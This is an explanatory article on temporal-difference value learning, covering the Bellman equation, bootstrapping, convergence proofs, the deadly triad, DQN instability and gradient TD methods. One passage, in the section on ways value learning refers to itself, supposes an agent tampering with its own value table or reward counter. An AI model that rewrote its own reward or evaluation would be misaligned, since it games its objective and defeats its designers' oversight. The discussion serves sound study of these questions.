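# Agents that predict their own future value estimates, and when such learning is stable

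## What it means for an agent to predict its own later evaluations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn to act well from rewards instead of worked examples. Rewards often come late. A careless move in a board game, for example, may have no effect on reward until fifty moves later. Most methods therefore have the agent keep, for each situation, an estimate of how much reward is still to come. Many train that estimate in a way that looks circular, in which the agent waits one step, makes a new estimate, and corrects the earlier one to match. This approach is old and still central, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) includes it among the ideas a newcomer should learn before any particular algorithm. But estimates trained on later estimates can agree with one another and still be wrong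 about the world. The circularity also increases when the agent acts on its estimates or can influence the system that produces them.

### Returns, values and the Bellman equation

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) sets out the usual vocabulary at length. This vocabulary separates the agent, which learns and decides, from the environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent is in some state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, always a single number, and enters a new state. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property).

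One example is a robot that collects empty cans. Each run begins in a hallway, where the robot can only move to the office, picking up one can on the way for a reward of 1. In the office, it can either search, which turns up four cans half the time and nothing the other half, or leave with the one can that is always by the door. Either action ends the run.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, each later one weighted down by a further factor of the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

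Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the return from the hallway is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if the robot searches and finds four cans, and 1 if it searches and finds none.

A policy, written π, gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return when the agent starts in that state and follows π. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. If the robot's policy is always to search, the office has value 2 and the hallway has value 2.8, the average of 4.6 and 1.

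There is a shorter route to that 2.8. Take γ out of every term of the return after the first, and what remains in the brackets is the return from the next step:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γ(Rₜ₊₂ + γRₜ₊₃ + …) = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Now take the expectation of both sides, given that the agent is in state s. The left side is V(s) by definition. On the right, the expected return from whichever state comes next is, again by definition, the value of that state; the Markov property matters here, because it makes the route by which the agent arrived irrelevant. So

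V(s) = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

This is the Bellman equation. It sets V(s) equal to the average of r + γV(s′) over the actions the policy may choose and the rewards r and next states s′ that may follow. For the hallway it gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, as before. The value function is the equation's only solution, so any numbers that satisfy it in every state are the true values.

### Learning a guess from a guess

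The robot does not know how often searches succeed, so it cannot compute that expectation. It can only go on runs and adjust a table of estimates. From here on V stands for the numbers in that table, which may be wrong. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, replaces the expectation with the one transition the agent has just seen:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

The quantity in brackets is the TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the present estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the table has 1 for the hallway and 2 for the office, the office estimate is correct, and α is 0.5. The robot leaves the hallway, picks up its can and enters the office. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, the TD error is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, and the hallway's estimate rises to 1 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.9 before the robot has searched anything.

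The simpler alternative, called the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the run ends and use the actual return as the target. After a successful search, the target is 4.6 and the hallway's estimate rises to 2.8. After an unsuccessful one, the target is 1 and the estimate stays at 1. The average of the two results is 1.9, the same as the TD update gave, but the Monte Carlo estimate varies with the outcome of the search, while the TD estimate does not. The TD update trains one of the learner's estimates on another, which is called bootstrapping.

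Bootstrapping reduces variance and also lets an agent learn sooner. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects a thirty-minute trip home but, after twenty-five minutes, is stuck in a jam and expects to need another twenty-five. A Monte Carlo learner can't revise the original estimate until the driver gets home, while a TD learner moves it towards fifty minutes immediately. Waiting for the outcome may not be an option in tasks that run very long or never end.

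The drawback is bias. If the table had held 3 for the office instead of 2, the hallway's target would have been 3.7 on every run, which is 0.9 too high. Only experience in the office could have revealed the error, no matter how many trips the agent made down the hallway.

Whether it is better to learn from a later estimate than from the final outcome depends on how good that estimate is. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, argued for using the later estimate with the example of a board position that long experience has shown to lose nine times in ten. A player reaches it from a position never seen before, and then happens to win. A Monte Carlo learner rates the new position as winning, while a TD learner rates it as bad, which is the better conclusion because what happened after the bad position was mostly luck. Sutton also noted that the TD learner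 would be wrong if the bad position always led to a win when reached from the new one. The later estimate would miss this because the state description leaves out something relevant about the past.

A toy data set in Sutton and Barto shows the difference more clearly. State B appears in eight runs and yields 1 in six of them and 0 in two, so its estimated value is 3/4. State A appears once, in a run that moves from A to B with no reward and then ends with 0. Monte Carlo learning puts A at 0, which matches the only return observed from A. TD learning, repeated over the same data until it settles, puts A at 3/4, because A led to B. If the process is Markov, 3/4 will predict better. In practice, TD methods have usually learned faster than Monte Carlo methods on tasks that involve chance, though Sutton and Barto noted that nobody had proved this in general.

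### Samuel's checkers player

The practice is about thirty years older than its theory. In 1959 Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a program for the IBM 704 computer that scored board positions with a weighted sum of sixteen features, drawn from a set of thirty-eight. It looked several moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach, and worked back to the present, assuming the opponent would always choose the branch worst for the program. To learn, it saved each position's score and compared it, on its next turn, with the score from a new look-ahead. The difference between the two is essentially what is now called a TD error. If the later score was higher, features that had counted in favour of the earlier position gained weight. Samuel described the aim as making the present score look like the score at the end of the most likely line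 of play.

He also saw that it was odd to use the scoring formula as the only standard for improving that same formula. He argued that look-ahead makes the quality of the formula matter less, so that even a crude score can be used to judge a change in fortunes over a long enough stretch of moves. But he admitted in a footnote that the program might keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. A score based on those features would always agree with later scores, so there would be no error to correct, even though the score would carry no information about who was winning.

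The Bellman equation shows why the worry was sound. In a game with no discount and no reward until the end, the equation only requires a mid-game position's value to equal the expected value of the next position. Giving every position the same value satisfies this requirement. Something the learner cannot set, normally the reward for winning or losing, is needed to rule out such solutions. Samuel relied on a feature for piece advantage that he fixed by hand and the program could not alter. He remarked that if its sign were reversed, the program would learn to play give-away checkers better and better.

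He reported no collapse into square-counting, but he did find instability. An early version of the program compared new scores with old ones computed before its latest change of weights, which caused oscillation. He likened this to an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. A first series of 28 self-play games was erratic, though by the end the program played at what he called a better-than-average level. After several repairs, a second series was much steadier. Twenty-eight games is a small sample, and he warned that those games did not prove the procedure stable.

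Sutton called Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference (TD) method, and generalized its approach to predicting anything that unfolds over time. If a forecaster says on Monday that there is a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, then raises it to 75% on Tuesday, a TD method would raise the forecast for days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday. Sutton also gave the first proof that such a method converges, for a restricted class of problems.

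### Three things that are easy to confuse

Predicting the return is a matter of cans. The right figure for the hallway is 2.8, and enough runs will expose any other.

An agent that predicts its own later estimate is predicting an entry in its value table, whether or not that entry is correct. Suppose the office starts with a bad estimate of 10. The hallway's target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and if the hallway's estimate is also 10, its TD error is exactly zero. The robot predicts its next estimate perfectly, yet its estimate for the hallway is more than three times the correct value. In this task the error cannot last, because the run ends in the office, where the target depends only on the cans collected and not on any estimate. The office's estimate gradually falls towards 2, and the hallway's estimate falls after it.

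Acting to make the later estimate high is also different from predicting it, and the TD update doesn't do it. The update moves the hallway's estimate towards the office's, but it does not determine where the robot goes. An agent that picks its actions by their estimated value does head for states it rates highly, which is normally desirable because a high estimate is supposed to indicate a high return. When the estimate is wrong, the agent can head for a state with a low return. If a storeroom is rated at 5 but worth 1, the robot will keep going there until a few visits correct the rating. The problem is more serious if some action could write a larger number into the table without producing any extra cans. Whether an agent has any reason to take such an action depends on whether it decides using its present evaluation or the altered one.

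### Four ways in which value learning refers to itself

The most familiar feedback loop arises because the agent's own estimates help set its learning targets. In TD learning, the hallway's target changes whenever the office's estimate does, whereas the targets in ordinary supervised learning are fixed in a data set. This does not prevent the estimates from converging when the policy is fixed and each state has its own table entry. But when states share parameters, as they do in a neural network, raising the hallway's estimate can also raise the office's, and therefore the hallway's target. Under some conditions, the estimates then grow without limit.

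A value also depends on what the agent itself will do later. The hallway is worth 2.8 to a robot that will search the office and 1.9 to one that will leave. A learning robot may change from one to the other, so its estimate is partly a prediction of its own behavior. An on-policy learner evaluates the policy that is producing its data, while an off-policy learner evaluates a different policy from the one that produced its data. If the robot searches on only one run in ten, it can still estimate the value of always searching by counting each searching run ten times and ignoring the rest. This correction is right on average, but the estimate then depends entirely on a few heavily weighted runs.

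Predictions can also shape the evidence that would test them. Suppose two early searches find nothing and, with α at 0.5, the estimate for searching drops from 2 to 0.5. Leaving is worth a reliable 1. A robot that always takes the action with the higher estimate will now leave every time, so it will never collect the evidence that searching is worth twice as much, and its estimate will stay too low. Designers deal with this by making agents explore, which means sometimes taking actions with lower estimates. Predictions can also affect the evidence by changing what other people do, as when a forecast of heavy traffic on one road sends drivers to another.

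Finally, the agent may be able to affect whatever does the evaluating. The standard theory excludes this by definition. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, however much the agent may know about it, because reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such agents "dualistic" because they are outside their world and interact with it only through input and output channels, as someone playing a video game does through the controller and the screen. An embedded agent is inside the world it is trying to influence. It has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Demski and Garrabrant ask how such an agent could be sure that improving itself would not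 change its original goals for the worse.

The can-collecting robot's table of estimates and the counter that issues its rewards are both stored on a chip inside its own casing, where either could be tampered with. If something writes a 10 into the table, later runs will gradually correct it. But if the counter is reset to give a reward of 10 for an empty room, the learning rule will still work as designed and will settle on the wrong values.

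## When estimates built on estimates converge and when they diverge

If the policy is fixed, only the simplest of these feedback loops remains, in which the agent's estimates help set their own targets. The agent only has to predict values, and the true values do not change while it learns.

Consider a state that leads back to itself on every step and pays a reward of 1 each time, with γ = 0.9. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A Monte Carlo learner would never finish its first run. A bootstrapping learner can start with any estimate, say 0, and keep replacing it with the reward plus 0.9 times the current estimate. The estimates are then 0, 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on towards 10. Each replacement multiplies the error by 0.9, from 10 to 9 to 8.1 to 7.29, even though the reward of 1 is the only outside information the learner receives.

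### Why a table of estimates converges

The same thing happens with many states. The Bellman operator, written T, turns one table of estimates into another by replacing every entry with its expected target:

(TV)(s) = E[R + γV(S′) | S = s]

Apply T to two different tables, V and U. The expected rewards are the same in both, so they cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. What remains in each state is γ times the average difference between V and U over the next states. An average cannot be larger than the largest number in it, so

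max |TV − TU| ≤ γ max |V − U|

A map is a contraction if it multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some fixed factor below 1. If U is the true value function, which T leaves unchanged, the inequality means that each application of T shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its former size. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point and that applying the map repeatedly converges to it geometrically from any starting point. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (Chen and Maguluri, 2026) bases its survey of learning algorithms on this theorem.

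A real agent sees one sampled transition at a time and moves its estimate only part of the way toward each new target. Chen and Maguluri collect bounds on the resulting error. With a constant step size, the influence of the starting estimates shrinks geometrically, but some noise remains, in proportion to the step size. If the step size is instead c/k, where k counts the updates and c is a constant, the noise dies away too, and the mean squared error falls as 1/k when c is large enough. If c is too small, convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

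The agent will also update some entries more often than others. With a table, this only slows learning. For Q-learning, a method that learns action values, Chen and Maguluri give a contraction factor of 1 − d(1 − γ), where d is the share of updates that go to the least-updated entry. The same calculation works for state values under a fixed policy. If γ is 0.9 and the least-updated entry gets one update in a hundred, the factor is 0.999 per update. This is slow, but the errors still shrink as long as every entry gets some share of the updates.

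### Estimates that agree and are wrong

If the reward in the looping state is 0 and γ is 1, the target is the estimate itself, so the TD error is zero whatever the estimate is. An estimate of 7 is then as stable as an estimate of 0. The TD error is also zero for any table with the same number in every entry, which was Samuel's worry about features that never change. If the reward is 1 instead and the task never ends, the return is infinite, so the estimate keeps rising by 1 at every replacement. Tasks that are sure to end are different because the value after the end is zero by definition, and the other estimates have to fit it.

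A discount just below 1 brings back the unique solution, but estimates can nearly agree with their targets and still be far from that solution. Suppose every entry agrees with its expected target to within ε. The largest error is then at most ε plus γ times itself, which means it is at most ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.1, the error can be as large as 1 when γ is 0.9 and 10 when γ is 0.99. For example, the looping state with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99 has a true value of 100. An estimate of 90 is off by 10, but its target is 1 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.1, so its TD error is only 0.1 and an agent that judged its estimates by how well they agreed with one another would consider it nearly right.

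### Shared weights and the projected fixed point

Most interesting tasks have too many states for a table. Function approximation computes all the values from a smaller set of shared weights. In the linear case, every state has a list of numbers called features, and its estimated value is a weighted sum of them, as in Samuel's scoring formula. The TD update then adjusts the weights w according to the features φ(S) of the state just left:

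w ← w + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]φ(S)

A table is the special case in which every state has its own feature. When states share features, the Bellman targets may form a function that no choice of weights can produce.

The main positive result is a theorem by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*. It assumes that the agent follows a fixed policy and learns along one endless run, updating each state as often as the policy visits it. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the run must settle into a single long-run distribution over states, called the stationary distribution. No feature may be a linear combination of the others. The step sizes must be set in advance and never increase. They must sum to infinity, so that the weights can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies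 out. These conditions guarantee convergence when the number of states is finite. Infinitely many states require further conditions, such as a limit on how fast the features can grow.

Under these conditions the weights converge with probability 1. To describe the limit, let Π be the projection that takes any function of the state to the closest one the weights can represent. Closeness here means the average squared difference, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. TD learning converges to the only representable function that satisfies

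V = ΠTV

Applying the Bellman operator to this V may give a function that the weights cannot represent, but projecting that function gives V again.

The theorem covers a family of methods called TD(λ), which differ in how much they bootstrap. A target can contain one actual reward followed by an estimate, or two actual rewards followed by an estimate, and so on. TD(λ) takes a weighted average of all of these, in which each additional reward multiplies the weight by λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only the one-step target is left. At λ = 1 the target is the full return, with no bootstrapping at all. For other values of λ, the averaged target replaces T in the equation above. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bounded the error of the limit as follows:

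error of the limit ≤ (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) × error of the best representable function

If the weights can represent the true values, the right-hand side is zero and TD learning finds them for every λ. Otherwise, bootstrapping can increase the error. With γ = 0.9, the factor in the bound is 10 at λ = 0, 5.5 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. A footnote in the paper gives a tighter bound, due to V. Papavassiliou, that reduces the factor at λ = 0 from 10 to about 2.3.

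A small example shows how the limit can differ from the best fit. A process has two states, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and at each step it is equally likely to move to either. With γ = 0.9, the true values are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The learner has a single weight w, and its badly chosen features force it to value A at w and B at 2w. The best fit is w = 2.9, which values A at 2.9 and B at 5.8.

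One-step TD settles where the expected updates from the two states sum to zero. The average next estimate is 1.5w, so the target is 1 + 1.35w in the paying state and 1.35w in the idle one. Leaving out the step size, the paying state moves w by 1 + 1.35w − w = 1 + 0.35w. The idle state has a feature of 2, so it moves w by 2 × (1.35w − 2w) = −1.3w. These sum to zero when w = 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which gives values of 1.05 and 2.11, both less than half the true values. The root-mean-square error is 3.6, compared with 2.1 for the best fit, so the ratio of about 1.7 is within both bounds. More data would not help, because the average update is already zero.

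In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, Bertsekas constructed a case in which the solution gets steadily worse as λ falls from 1 towards 0. Not bootstrapping at all would avoid this problem, but a better limit is of little use if the learner takes too long to reach it, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy noted that values of λ below 1 often made learning considerably faster in experiments. The best amount of bootstrapping is still an open question. Chen and Maguluri give upper bounds on the error as explicit functions of λ, but they point out that settling the question would also require matching lower bounds.

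### Where the proof needs on-policy data

The convergence argument for tables used the largest error in any state. It fails with shared weights, because a projection that reduces the average error may increase the largest one. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead used the average squared error, weighted by the stationary distribution.

Let e(s) be the error in state s. Applying T replaces it with γ times the average of e over the states that can follow s. By Jensen's inequality, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the new squared error in s is at most γ² times the average of e² over those states.

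We now average over s, using the stationary distribution. "Stationary" means that if the agent's present state has this distribution, so does its next state. The average of e² over next states therefore equals its average over present states, and T multiplies the weighted error by at most γ. The projection cannot increase that error, since it picks the closest point under the same weighting, so ΠT is a contraction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives this proof in a few lines.

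Only the step from next states to present states needs on-policy data. If the agent's data come from another distribution, they may rarely include the next states. A large error in such a state adds little to the average error before T is applied, but it can add much more afterwards, because many common states take their targets from it. T still contracts under the stationary weighting, but the projection now uses the data's weighting, so the combination may increase errors.

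The proof's requirement on sampling cannot simply be dropped. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter conference paper by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, reported that for any sampling distribution other than the stationary one, there is a process and a set of features for which one-step TD diverges. The stationary distribution is usually unknown in advance, so in practice the only way to sample from it is to follow the policy and learn from the states it visits.

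### Two states and one weight

The best-known example of divergence, also by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, has two states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce the problem. An entry state always leads to a looping state, which always leads back to itself. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The learner has one weight, w, and values the entry state at w and the looping state at 2w. Setting w to 0 makes both estimates correct.

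Suppose γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.1, and the agent only updates the entry state. If w starts at 1, the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the TD error is 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. But the looping state's value depends on the same weight, so the target also rises, to 1.944, and the TD error grows to 0.864. Every update multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred updates w is about 2,200. If w starts at −1, it falls just as fast. The correct answer, w = 0, is still a fixed point, but the updates push any other w away from it.

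Updating the looping state pulls w back. Its estimate is 2w and its target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so the TD error is −0.2w. The feature is 2, so with a step size of 0.1 the change is 0.1 × 2 × (−0.2w) = −0.04w. That is half the size of the 0.08w that an update of the entry state adds. If the agent updates the looping state k times for each update of the entry state, the average change is proportional to

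0.08w − 0.04kw

and w shrinks only if k is greater than 2. (This is the exact condition when the steps are small. With a step size of 0.1 and updates made one after another, compounding lowers the threshold slightly, to about 1.9.)

The threshold depends strongly on the discount, since k must be greater than (2γ − 1)/(4(1 − γ)). For γ below one half, w shrinks whichever state the agent updates. At γ = 0.99, the agent must update the looping state more than 24 times for each update of the entry state. If it updates the two states equally often, w diverges for any γ above 5/6.

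An agent that learns along an actual run avoids this problem because it leaves the entry state once and updates the looping state at every step after that. The problem arises when the data are collected in a different way. Kang considers a case where 99% of the data come from the entry state and γ is 0.99. The average update then increases w by about 0.97 times the step size times w, so w grows exponentially.

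### The deadly triad

The example combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three makes the example safe. If each state had its own table entry, the entry state's estimate would move to 0.9 times the looping state's estimate and stop there, because the target would no longer move. If the target were the full return, it would be 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. On-policy data would update the looping state often enough to shrink w.

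Learning can be unstable even when the weights can represent the true values. A well-known example, published by Leemon Baird in 1995, has seven states and eight weights, so there are more weights than values to represent, and every reward is again 0. The agent learns about a policy that always goes to the seventh state, but its data come from a policy that goes there only one time in seven and otherwise picks one of the other six at random. The estimated value of each of those six states is twice its own weight plus a shared weight. The seventh state's estimated value is its own weight plus twice the shared weight.

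The shared weight acts like w in the two-state example. Raising the value of one of the six states through the shared weight raises its target by almost twice as much. Updates to these six states increase the shared weight, and only updates to the seventh decrease it. The weights grow without limit even if the agent replaces its samples with exact expected updates of every state, so random noise is not the cause either.

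Baird's example also shows that reweighting the data, the usual correction for off-policy learning, does not always prevent divergence. Reweighting makes the target right on average, but it does not change how often the agent updates each state, so too few updates still come from the seventh state.

On-policy data do not guarantee convergence when the approximation is nonlinear, as it is in a neural network. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a process with three states and no rewards, whose estimated values depend on a single parameter. As the parameter increases, the three values trace a spiral outwards from zero. The Bellman operator moves any point on the spiral closer to zero but also rotates it, so the nearest point that the approximation can represent is further out along the spiral than the starting point. Learning therefore moves the estimates outwards, and both the parameter and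 the values diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether ordinary neural networks could diverge in the same way.

### What happened in deep networks

By the mid-2010s, the deep Q-network (DQN) had successfully combined all three parts of the triad. It learned to play many Atari video games with a neural network trained by Q-learning. Its targets contained its own estimates, and it learned from a memory of past transitions that older versions of its policy had produced. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues investigated why it did not diverge.

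"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" reports experiments with variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings per game and three runs of each combination. The settings varied each part of the triad by degrees. The networks came in four sizes, and the targets used 1, 3 or 10 actual rewards before the bootstrapped estimate. The agents also differed in how strongly they favoured transitions with large TD errors when sampling from memory, which takes the data further from what the policy would produce. They computed the bootstrapped estimate in one of four ways.

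Rewards in these experiments lay between −1 and 1, and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that bound. This happened in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning and 33% with inverse double Q-learning, a variant that reduces the overestimation caused by taking the maximum of noisy estimates. The most stable variants computed their targets with a separate, slowly updated copy of the network.

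No run diverged without limit. Estimates often rose past a million and then fell back below 100. A modified two-state example behaves similarly. If the values are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the agent learns both u and w, the values at first seem to diverge and then return to zero. This suggests that extra parameters can help the estimates recover, although a toy example cannot show that the large networks recovered for the same reason.

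Less bootstrapping reduced plain Q-learning's rate of soft divergence from 94% of runs with one-step targets to 21% with ten-step targets. Favouring transitions with large errors raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52% to 77%. Larger networks soft-diverged in 67% of plain Q-learning runs, compared with 53% for small ones. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, because a network with enough capacity to keep states apart should behave more like a table. The larger networks still played better overall.

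Agents with unrealistic value estimates generally played worse. But some plain Q-learning agents had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the estimates ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

These results are good evidence that unlimited divergence was rare in this family of agents, but weaker evidence about the triad itself. The agents' policies changed as they learned, so the experiments mixed the feedback from bootstrapping with the effects of choosing actions by the same estimates. The threshold was also lenient. Attainable values in most games are far below 100, so a run's estimates could have been badly wrong and still stayed under it.

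### Recent work on instability

More recent work has looked for causes inside the networks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, argue that several kinds of instability feed one another. One is a version of the two-state problem. It arises because these networks usually use one description of the state for all actions but give each action its own output. Suppose an action earns a reward and leads to a state that looks much like the previous one. Raising the action's value in the previous state also raises it in the new one. The next target then probably uses the same action, and the value rises again.

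Unlike w in the two-state example, this value has a ceiling. If the estimates in the two states rise together, the update becomes Q ← r + γQ, the same as for the looping state at the start of this section, and Q settles at r/(1 − γ). With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, exactly the threshold that van Hasselt and colleagues used for soft divergence. A value updated this way could therefore be far too high without ever exceeding the threshold.

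The evidence for the loop is suggestive. In the Atari game *Alien*, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best-rated action in the next state was the same as the action just taken. With 18 possible actions and batches of 32 transitions, chance would give fewer than two matches per batch, and the counts were consistently high. But repeating an action is often right in a video game, such as when moving down a corridor, so a high count does not prove that the values are wrong.

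Chen and colleagues also describe a failure in which the network gradually loses the ability to learn. When an agent trains many times on the same data, a few of the network's parameters can become very large while most hardly change. They measure this imbalance with a "spike ratio" and connect it to earlier findings that networks in long training runs develop inactive units and adapt poorly to new targets. Losing the ability to learn matters more for bootstrapping than for ordinary supervised learning, because the targets keep changing as the estimates improve. A network that can no longer adapt may keep its old errors even when the targets have become accurate. They also review work by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, who traced instability to how gradients behave in deep networks when the data keep changing.

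Agents that learn from a fixed data set may not recover as the Atari agents did. An Atari agent that overrates an action will eventually try it and see the result, but an agent with fixed data cannot. Kang cites 2021 work by Wang and colleagues, who found off-policy divergence with neural networks in this setting, even when the networks started from pre-trained features.

Kang studies a case of this kind from economics, where researchers try to infer people's preferences from records of their choices. Some of the methods estimate the value of always taking one reference action, such as keeping an old machine instead of replacing it. But the people in the records were free to choose other actions, so the states they reached are generally not the ones they would have reached by always taking the reference action. The data are therefore off-policy, and the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

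## Which of two estimates the update changes, and how feedback is reduced

A TD error is a mismatch between two estimates, and changing either one could remove it. When the robot's table had 1 for the hallway and 2 for the office, the target was 2.8 and the TD error was 1.8. Raising the hallway's estimate to 2.8 would bring the error to zero. So would lowering the office's estimate to 0, because the target would then be 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

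The TD update changes only the hallway's estimate. This makes sense because walking down the hallway teaches the robot nothing about what is in the office. But the same choice led to divergence in the two-state example, where raising the estimate also raised its target.

### Following the whole gradient

Most of machine learning trains by gradient descent, which means choosing a measure of error, working out how it changes with each weight, and stepping the weights in the direction that reduces it. Write δ for the TD error and take half its square as the measure. Both V(S) and V(S′) depend on the weights, so the step is

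w ← w + αδ[∇V(S) − γ∇V(S′)]

Here ∇V(S) lists how fast V(S) changes with each weight. In the linear case it is the feature vector φ(S). The ordinary TD update keeps only the first term in the brackets. It treats the target as a constant, so researchers call it a semi-gradient update, and programmers call treating the target this way a stop-gradient. In 1995 Baird proposed keeping both terms, which gives the residual-gradient update.

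The extra term stabilizes the two-state example, where the entry state has value w and the looping state 2w. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and updates to the entry state only, the brackets contain 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and δ is 0.8w. Each update therefore multiplies w by 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.936, compared with 1.08 for the semi-gradient update. Starting from w = 1, a hundred updates bring w to about 0.001 instead of 2,200. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on a fixed measure of error reduces that error on average, so it is also stable for off-policy data and neural networks.

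With a step size of 0.5, both updates raise the hallway's estimate in the robot's table to 1.9. The residual-gradient update also lowers the office's estimate, the only correct one, by 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.8 = 0.81, from 2 to 1.19. The remaining TD error is 0.17, compared with 0.9 after the semi-gradient update, so Baird's update does better by that measure, but only because it made the office's estimate wrong.

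With more runs, the estimates in this task will return to the true values, because the hallway always leads to the office and so the true values also give the smallest squared TD errors. When the next state is random, the estimates can stay wrong permanently.

### The A-split example

Sutton and Barto show this with three states. Every run starts in A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. The run then ends, with a reward of 1 from B or 0 from C. Rewards are not discounted, so the true values of A, B and C are 1/2, 1 and 0. Each state has its own table entry, the data are on-policy, and ordinary TD learning finds all three values.

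At those values, the step out of A always produces a TD error, +1/2 if the run goes to B and −1/2 if it goes to C. Neither error reflects a mistake, because the agent in A could not have known which way the run would go. The step out of B or C produces no error, so the mean squared TD error over the two steps is 1/8.

A different table makes this figure smallest. With A at 1/2 and B at b, a run through B contributes (b − 1/2)² + (1 − b)², which is lowest at b = 3/4. By the same argument, C goes to 1/4. Every TD error is then 1/4 in size, so the mean square is 1/16, half the figure for the true values. The residual-gradient update therefore settles on 1/2 for A, 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C. B has led to a reward of 1 on every visit, but the update puts it at 3/4 because it pulls B's estimate towards a prediction that the agent made before it knew it would reach B.

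So a low TD error does not prove that the estimates are accurate. Part of the error comes from bad estimates and part from new information that the learner could not have predicted. A learner that minimises the total will distort its estimates to reduce the second part. This is worse than the earlier problem, where tables could be self-consistent because nothing tied them to outcomes. Here every run ends in a real reward and the data are unlimited, yet the wrong table has a lower TD error than the right one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy with no diagnostic sign that anything is wrong.

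An obvious repair is to average the TD error in each state, which gives the Bellman error, and then square it. In A the +1/2 and −1/2 cancel, so the true values have zero error. But the gradient now multiplies two averages over the next state, one of the TD error and one of the slope of the next estimate. Using the same sampled next state for both brings back the chance component, and with it the 3/4 and 1/4. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting point. A simulator can provide them by returning to A and drawing again, which a robot in a real building cannot do.

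Even that fails when states share features. Sutton and Barto split A into two states, A1, which always leads to B, and A2, which always leads to C. Runs start in either with equal chance, and the two have identical features, so they must share one value. The learner sees the same data as before. But every transition is now deterministic, so there is no randomness to average out, and the Bellman error is smallest when B is valued at 3/4 and C at 1/4. The two processes produce the same data but have different minimisers, so a learner that sees only features cannot work out which answer to give, however much data it has.

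### Gradient TD methods

The projected fixed point that ordinary TD learning finds on-policy does not have this problem, because the data do determine it. Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and others introduced in 2008 and 2009, descend on the distance from that fixed point's equation, V = ΠTV. They avoid the need for two samples by learning a second set of weights, v, whose job is to predict the TD error from the features of the present state. Write h(S) for that prediction, v·φ(S). In one common version the updates are

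w ← w + α[δφ(S) − γh(S)φ(S′)]

v ← v + β[δ − h(S)]φ(S)

(Off-policy data also need the usual reweighting.) The first term for w is the semi-gradient update. Like Baird's, the correction changes the later estimate, but in proportion to the TD error the agent could have predicted rather than the one that occurred. In the A-split example, the errors on transitions out of A average zero at the true values, so h(A) is zero and the correction does not change the estimates for B and C. In the two-state example, the error is entirely predictable, so once v has learned to predict it, the correction is as strong as Baird's and w shrinks.

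With linear features and suitable step sizes, these methods converge to the TD fixed point even off-policy. They roughly double the computation, add a second step size to tune, and can be very slow. On Baird's seven-state example, Sutton and Barto found that the projected error, which these methods minimise, quickly fell almost to zero. The updates then barely changed the weights, and the error in the values was still close to 2 after 1,000 steps.

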